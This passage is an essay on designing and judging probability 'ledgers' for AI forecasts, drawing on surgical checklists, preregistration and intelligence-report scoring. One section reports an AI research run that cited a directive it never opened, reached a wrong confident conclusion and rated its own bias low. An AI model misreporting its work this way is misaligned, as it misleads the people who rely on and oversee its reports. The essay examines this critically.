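Many people will see only the top line of a ledger, often quoted by someone else, so it should give the number and how much that number could change. Budescu and colleagues recommend percentages, and *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* cites evidence that people can understand "10%" better than "10 in 100". The author can keep decimals for the calculations.

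The top line of the illustrative ledger could read, "There is about a 29% chance that AI systems will carry out AI research without human direction by the end of 2028. Tests in 2027 could move this figure to between 9% and 44%." The range comes from varying the probability of claim B from 0.18 to 0.92 while leaving A and C unchanged.

The table below puts the columns in the order readers are likely to need them. None of the experiments tested column order, so the order is a judgment based on how officials used the information. The revision triggers and record of changes would follow on the right.

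| Claim (illustrative) | Chance by the end of 2028 | Likely range at the end of 2027 | Evidence grade and reason | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Agents can do a research project's engineering unaided | 95% | 85% to 99% | Moderate: researchers tested only two projects | Little |
| B. Given A, agents can devise methods as good as those of human researchers on questions new to them | 60% | 18% to 92%, very wide because of the tests due in 2027 | Low: tests covered three questions and used 2026 models | Depends on which tests people trust; the 2027 tests may help |
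| C. Given A and B, developers let agents run research undirected | 50% | 40% to 60%, narrow because little new evidence is likely | Very low: no developer has faced this choice with such capable agents | A critic gives 20%; unlikely to be settled by 2028 |

The range comes right after the chance because the range helps readers decide whether to wait. The evidence grade stays beside the range because the range alone would be misleading in row C. Disagreement comes last, with a note on what might settle it, because reporting disagreement alone can encourage pointless delay.

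The reason beside a low grade should be specific, because "highly uncertain" would leave readers to guess, as did the sentence that reduced trust in the unemployment figures. A note above the table should state that the probabilities already take the grades into account. "Low confidence" is a poor label because readers can mistake it for a low probability.

A ledger's author should try the layout on a few people before publishing. *Alternative Presentations* describes a trial of instructions for COVID-19 home tests. When quarantine was the right choice, 33% of people who read the officially authorized instructions failed to choose it, compared with 14% of those who read a carefully pretested version. The ledger's author could ask ten people what chance the author gives the conclusion, and whether "very low" in row C means that developers will probably refuse. If several get either answer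 wrong, the layout needs more work.

Checking whether readers update correctly requires knowing the probability they started with. Suppose a reader gives claim B a probability of 0.20, then hears that a model has passed the repeat of Epoch AI's test. The author's trigger raises B to 0.82, but that is right only for someone who started at 0.60. The pass has a likelihood ratio of 3, so this reader's odds should rise from 0.25 to 0.75, a probability of 0.43. A failure, with a likelihood ratio of one half, should lower the reader's probability to 0.11.

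The ledger should therefore print the likelihood ratio beside each trigger, so that people who disagree with the author can still use it. The author can then also test readers with an invented result. A reader who starts at 0.20, accepts the author's likelihood ratio and moves to about 0.43 has used the ledger to update. One who jumps to 0.82 has copied the author's conclusion, and one who stays at 0.20 has ignored the evidence.

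## Telling a useful ledger from a display of rigor

Someone reading a new ledger usually can't tell from its columns whether the author thought hard about the numbers or added a table to a finished essay. The reader has to look for parts that a careless author would find hard to produce.

### Which parts are hard to fake

Economists call a visible feature a signal when people use it to judge something they can't see. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, employers can learn something about applicants from a degree even if the applicants learned nothing from their studies, as long as less able people find a degree much harder to earn. Employers would learn nothing from a degree that anyone could buy for $20.

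Suppose, with invented numbers, that an author would work 20 hours to earn readers' trust. Adding probabilities and grades takes three hours, whether or not the author has thought about them, so careful and careless authors will both do it. Writing dated conditions for revision, checking them and publishing the results takes ten hours. A careless author who doesn't intend to revise anything also risks embarrassment, which they would work 30 hours to avoid.

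If readers always notice when the careless author ignores a trigger, that author loses 40 hours by writing triggers and so won't write them. If readers notice one time in ten, the expected loss is only 13 hours, and the careless author will write triggers too. The break-even point is one time in three (10 + 30/3 = 20). A dated trigger is therefore a good signal only if somebody is likely to check it.

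A feature of a ledger is stronger evidence of care the higher its likelihood ratio, which is the share of careful ledgers that have it divided by the share of careless ones that do. Consider a reader who initially thinks a ledger is 50% likely to be careful. If 90% of careful ledgers and 80% of careless ones have evidence grades, finding grades should raise that probability only to 53%. If 60% of careful ledgers and 10% of careless ones report what happened to an earlier trigger, finding such a report should raise it from 50% to 86%.

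| Part of the ledger | Cheap version | Version that is harder to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Separate claims | A conclusion cut into several sentences | Wording that lets a stranger settle each claim |
| Probability | A number | A number that someone else will score after the deadline |
| Evidence grade | A label | A label with reasons that a second grader has checked |
| Revision trigger | "We will reconsider if the evidence changes" | A threshold and a date, with a real chance of being met |
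| Record of changes | "Updated regularly" | Old entries stored where the author cannot edit them |

Confidence labels have misled people before. The National Intelligence University counts the flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs among those that used confidence language without explaining it. Explanations can also be empty, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence tells analysts to avoid boilerplate when they explain why a judgment has changed.

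An author can also write a precise trigger that will almost certainly never fire, such as "all leading AI developers close by June 2027". Readers should therefore check the probability the author gives each trigger. In the illustrative ledger, these probabilities are 0.09, 0.44 and 0.30. If the triggers are independent, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will fire and require a large public revision.

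### How the surgical checklist spread

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist, a simple 19-item form meant to make operating teams talk to each other and give consistent care, spread very quickly on the strength of early results. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) compared patients at eight hospitals around the world before and after the checklist was introduced, and found that the death rate fell by almost half.

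Britain's National Health Service began a nationwide program within weeks. Starting in July 2010, Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with those in three months afterward. More than a third of the hospitals in the study had begun using one in April 2010.

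| Study | Hospitals | Patients or operations, before and after | Deaths, before and after | Complications, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cities, 2009 | 8 | 3,733 and 3,955 | 1.5% and 0.8% | 11.0% and 7.0% |
| Ontario, 2014 | 101 | 109,341 and 106,370 | 0.71% and 0.65% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so the checklist may have saved some lives there, but the near-halving seen in 2009 did not recur. By 2013, almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals were reporting 99% or 100% compliance.

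David Urbach and Justin Dimick debated these results with two of the checklist's champions, Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019). Haynes and Gawande objected that Ontario's study was too quick and included many minor operations. They pointed to Scotland, where deaths after surgery fell by 39% during a program that gave hospitals careful support, and to England, where an early mandate without such support led to a lot of paperwork but inconsistent use. Urbach and Dimick replied that hospitals and teams that complete a safety program differ from those that don't, so comparing them exaggerates the benefit. Both sides want hospitals to keep using checklists. On either account, requiring hospitals to fill in the form achieved much less than people had reason to expect from the first results.

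Paperwork can also hide how little of a checklist a team uses. In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) watched videos of 45 operations at a Copenhagen hospital. The patients' records showed that the teams had completed 89% of checklist items, but the videos showed 47%. The researchers counted an item only if someone said it aloud, so they may have missed some silent checks, and they studied a single operating room. *Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026) discusses a similar gap in Belgium and points out that the person who reports compliance is usually on the team and may feel pressure to report good results. An author who keeps the record of changes to their own ledger is in the same position.

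### Preregistration and registered reports

Preregistration is closer to a revision trigger. Researchers deposit a dated study plan before they see the data, so they can't quietly choose whichever analysis gives the best result. The journal *Psychological Science* gave a badge to articles with such plans.

Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, collected the journal's first 38 badged plans. They set aside 11 because it was unclear which document was the final plan or the plan lacked basic details, and compared the other 27 with the published studies. Two studies followed their plans completely and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 had at least one departure the article did not fully disclose, most often in the analysis or the rules for excluding data.

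Departing from a plan is often sensible, and some departures were trivial. One team recruited 81 children instead of 80, and disclosed this. But readers who saw only the badge would have thought the researchers had followed their plans. More recent papers seem to have the same problem. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only 28% of the papers it checked had followed their plans or disclosed every departure.

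Readers can also infer little about a study's results from the badge. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies did not have fewer positive results, smaller effects or fewer statistical errors.

Registered reports use the same kind of plan, but the journal reviews it and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) looked at the first hypothesis in 71 registered reports and 152 standard psychology articles. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the standard articles but only 44% of the registered reports. Part of this gap could exist because researchers choose registered reports for ideas they already doubt, but the gap is very large. *Questionable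 Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers judged registered reports to be more rigorous than standard papers and no less novel.

With ordinary preregistration, nobody has to compare the article with the plan, and a journal can still reject a disappointing result. Registered reports prevent the journal from rejecting a paper because of its results. A ledger's author could do something similar by sending the triggers to an outside editor before publication. The editor would check the wording, keep a copy, and publish each result on the agreed date, whether or not the author liked it.

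### Scoring the form of intelligence reports

An outside editor needs a way to judge a ledger, and the intelligence agencies' experience shows how this can go wrong. ODNI requires every agency to evaluate its products against the nine tradecraft standards in ICD 203. Raters use a 26-page scale that scores most of the standards from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent). Two people agree on the ratings and a third checks them.

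In 2019, Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues reported that individual raters using the scale agreed poorly, but that combining three independent ratings gave reasonable reliability. Their raters also thought the scale encouraged box-ticking. One standard, for example, is that a report should properly distinguish information from assumptions. Judging this well requires identifying the assumptions, which is hard, so a tired rater may just check that the report labels some sentences as assumptions.

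Adding up the ratings makes matters worse. Eight of the nine standards have numerical ratings, for a maximum total of 24. A report that scored zero for logic and got top marks for everything else, including its charts, would score 21. Accuracy, the ninth standard, has no numerical rating, so it would not count. The scale does not include a total, but managers who want to compare reports will be tempted to calculate one.

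The scale has some value, since its ratings in another study broadly matched those of experts who used a different method. But the experts came from the research team, and nobody has an independent measure of a report's quality to test either method against. It is better to judge a ledger by looking for specific faults, any one of which could make it untrustworthy, than by giving it a total score. This is also quicker, because an experienced reader can often find a serious error without assessing every column.

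### An assessment that only looks careful

AI systems have made it very easy to produce a ledger that looks rigorous. *The Truth is Out There. Now Go Find It* offers a free set of instructions for having an AI system research claims by the standards of ICD 203 and several scientific bodies. According to *R0052* (2026), one run with Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 assessed 14 claims in about 45 minutes, scoring 44 sources and producing 57 files.

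An earlier page on the same website, *R0002/2026-03-13/C001 — Assessment* (2026), assesses a statement that the ICD 203 scale runs from "Remote" (1–5%) to "Almost certain" (95–99%). It concludes with "High" confidence that "Remote" is not an ICD 203 term. This is wrong, because ODNI's directive gives two sets of words for the same seven ranges, and the second set runs from "remote" to "nearly certain". The assessment also missed a smaller mistake in the statement, which took one term from each set, a practice that ODNI strongly discourages.

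An AI system apparently produced the page during a series of test runs, and the records behind the page show that the system failed twice to open the directive. It relied instead on a web page from the same office and on secondary sources that it rated as highly independent, although they all described the same directive. The search record, *DNI.gov ICD 203 Page* (2026), still lists the directive as evidence, with the note "Yes (attempted)". In *R0002/2026-03-13/C001 — Self-Audit* (2026), the system then rated its own risk of bias as low in all four categories and raised no flags.

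The page also misuses probability. It rates the statement "Likely (55–80%)", although the system had already concluded that two details were wrong, so it was using a probability term to mean "mostly right". *R0002/2026-03-13/C001 — Claim Definition* (2026) gives "Future ICD 203 revisions" as its revision trigger and schedules another review for March 2027. That trigger could not have caught this error, because finding it required checking the existing directive, not waiting for a new version.

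Eighteen days later, the run in *R0052* confirmed that the scale has "dual terminology". This seems to contradict the earlier finding, but the run's summary does not mention the conflict. When someone repeats research, the method deliberately withholds the old results from the AI system so that they can't influence it. This is a sensible precaution, but a person then has to compare the two results.

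One bad page does not show how often the method fails, and the website's author deserves credit for publishing the failed attempts. The author also recognizes the underlying problem, which is that AI, unlike human analysts, faces no career consequences for shoddy work. A long audit trail used to be fairly good evidence of careful work because it took days to write. AI can now write one quickly, so its length may no longer be evidence of care.

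### A test for outsiders

An outsider can check how well an author maintains a ledger in about an hour, using the ledger and an archived copy of its first version. The next table applies five checks to Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI. The warning signs are rough limits, and an author can have a good reason for crossing any of them except the fourth.

| Check | Warning sign | Carlsmith's report |
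|---|---|---|
| Share of triggers with a threshold and a date | Less than half | No triggers |
| Direction of revisions | Five or more, all the same way | One revision, upward |
| Delay between evidence and revision | Longer than the author's own schedule for checks | Unknown, because the note on the revision names no evidence |
| Claims dropped without notice | Any | None |
| Share of claims with the commonest grade | Most are "moderate" | No grades |

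If rises and falls were equally likely and independent, five revisions would all go the same way one time in 16. Such a run is suspicious but not conclusive, especially if the same news affected several claims. Honest authors can also raise their confidence in a nearly certain claim many times by small amounts, so the size of the revisions matters too. *AI 2027*'s forecasters would pass this check because they moved their dates later and then earlier.

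The last check is for "moderate" grades because intelligence analysts seem to use that label by default. A ledger full of low grades is less suspicious, since most evidence about AI risk is weak.

Carlsmith's report does badly on these checks, but it would be unfair to call it a display of rigor. He never promised to maintain it as a ledger. He also warned readers not to rely on his 5%, and critics published their own figures for each premise. The checks measure whether an author keeps a ledger up to date, and someone can think carefully about a question without doing that. They are most useful when an author claims to keep one.

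Authors who know about these checks can learn to pass them, just as a report can earn points for labeling its assumptions. The specimen page has a review date, a search record and an audit, but only someone who opens the directive can see its error. An outsider should therefore also pick some entries at random and read their sources. If a fifth of the entries in a large ledger misdescribe their sources, the chance of finding at least one bad entry is about 67% after checking five and 89% after checking ten.

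### Whether a display is better than prose

A defender of ledgers could reply that even a careless one gives critics something to attack. The specimen page supports this, because its claim about one word is precise enough for anyone with the directive to refute in a minute. The same misunderstanding might have gone unnoticed in a vague essay about "intelligence standards."

This is a good argument for short ledgers but a much weaker one for long ledgers, because critics have limited time. If a critic needed ten minutes for each of the 57 files from the 45-minute run, checking them all would take nine and a half hours, more than 12 times as long as producing them. Most critics would give up, and other readers might assume somebody had checked.

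A display of rigor also does harm if readers trust it more than they would trust an essay of the same quality. For example, a careless ledger might persuade an official who would have dismissed an equally careless essay. It would be fairly easy to test whether ledgers have this effect.

### A trial of ledgers against prose

Researchers could write 40 short analyses of AI questions that will settle within six months, such as whether a model will pass a certain test. Each would exist in three versions with the same evidence and the same overall probability:

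- ordinary prose
- prose with a table of probabilities and grades, but no triggers or reasons
- a full ledger, with triggers, likelihood ratios and reasons for the grades

The second version is a sham ledger, which would serve as a placebo. Without it, the researchers could not tell whether readers had benefited from the triggers and reasons or had only responded to the appearance of a table.

The researchers would randomly assign each participant to one version and give them ten analyses, two of which would contain a planted fault, such as a source that does not support the claim beside it. Participants would give their probability before and after reading each analysis, and rate how much they trusted it. A month later, everyone would receive the same new evidence and revise their probabilities. The main outcome would be the Brier score of these final probabilities on the eight sound analyses,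 and the second would be how much less people trusted the faulty ones. At the end, the researchers would tell participants about the planted faults.

The size of the trial depends on how small a benefit is worth detecting. Suppose a typical Brier score is 0.20 and people's average scores have a standard deviation of 0.08, which a pilot study would need to check. An improvement of 0.016 would be 8% of the typical score, similar to the gain from brief training in forecasting, and would equal 0.2 standard deviations. The number of people needed in each group is then

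2 × (2.24 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 474

The 2.24 limits the overall chance of a false positive to 5% when the researchers compare the full ledger with both other versions. The 0.84 gives each comparison an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size. To allow for a fifth of participants dropping out, the trial should recruit about 1,800 people. Paying each of them $15 an hour for 90 minutes would cost about $40,000.

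| Result | What it would favor |
|---|---|
| Readers of the full ledger are more accurate than both other groups, and better at distrusting the faulty analyses | Ledgers improve updating |
| Both tables raise trust in sound and faulty analyses alike, with no gain in accuracy | Ledgers mainly signal rigor |
| Both tables improve accuracy by the same amount | Numbers or layout help, but triggers and reasons add little |
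| The three groups hardly differ in accuracy or trust | Neither hypothesis |

The result could also be mixed. Readers of full ledgers might judge sound analyses more accurately but trust faulty ones too much, in which case ledgers would help only when someone had checked them first.

Having 1,800 people does not make up for having only 40 questions, because AI forecasts tend to be right or wrong together. If AI advanced unusually fast during those six months, whichever version made readers expect faster progress would seem more accurate. The researchers should choose questions on several subjects and repeat the trial with a new set.

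Testing whether ledgers help their authors would require a separate trial. Researchers could ask forecasters to analyze the same questions, with half writing ledgers and half writing essays, and collect everyone's probabilities privately each month. Both groups would have to expect to be scored at the end, because accountability alone improves forecasts. About 100 people in each group would be enough to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, but a trial of that size could easily miss a smaller benefit.

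Either trial should be a registered report, because the people most eager to run one will probably already like ledgers. A journal that accepts the plan in advance would have to publish the result even if the sham table did just as well.
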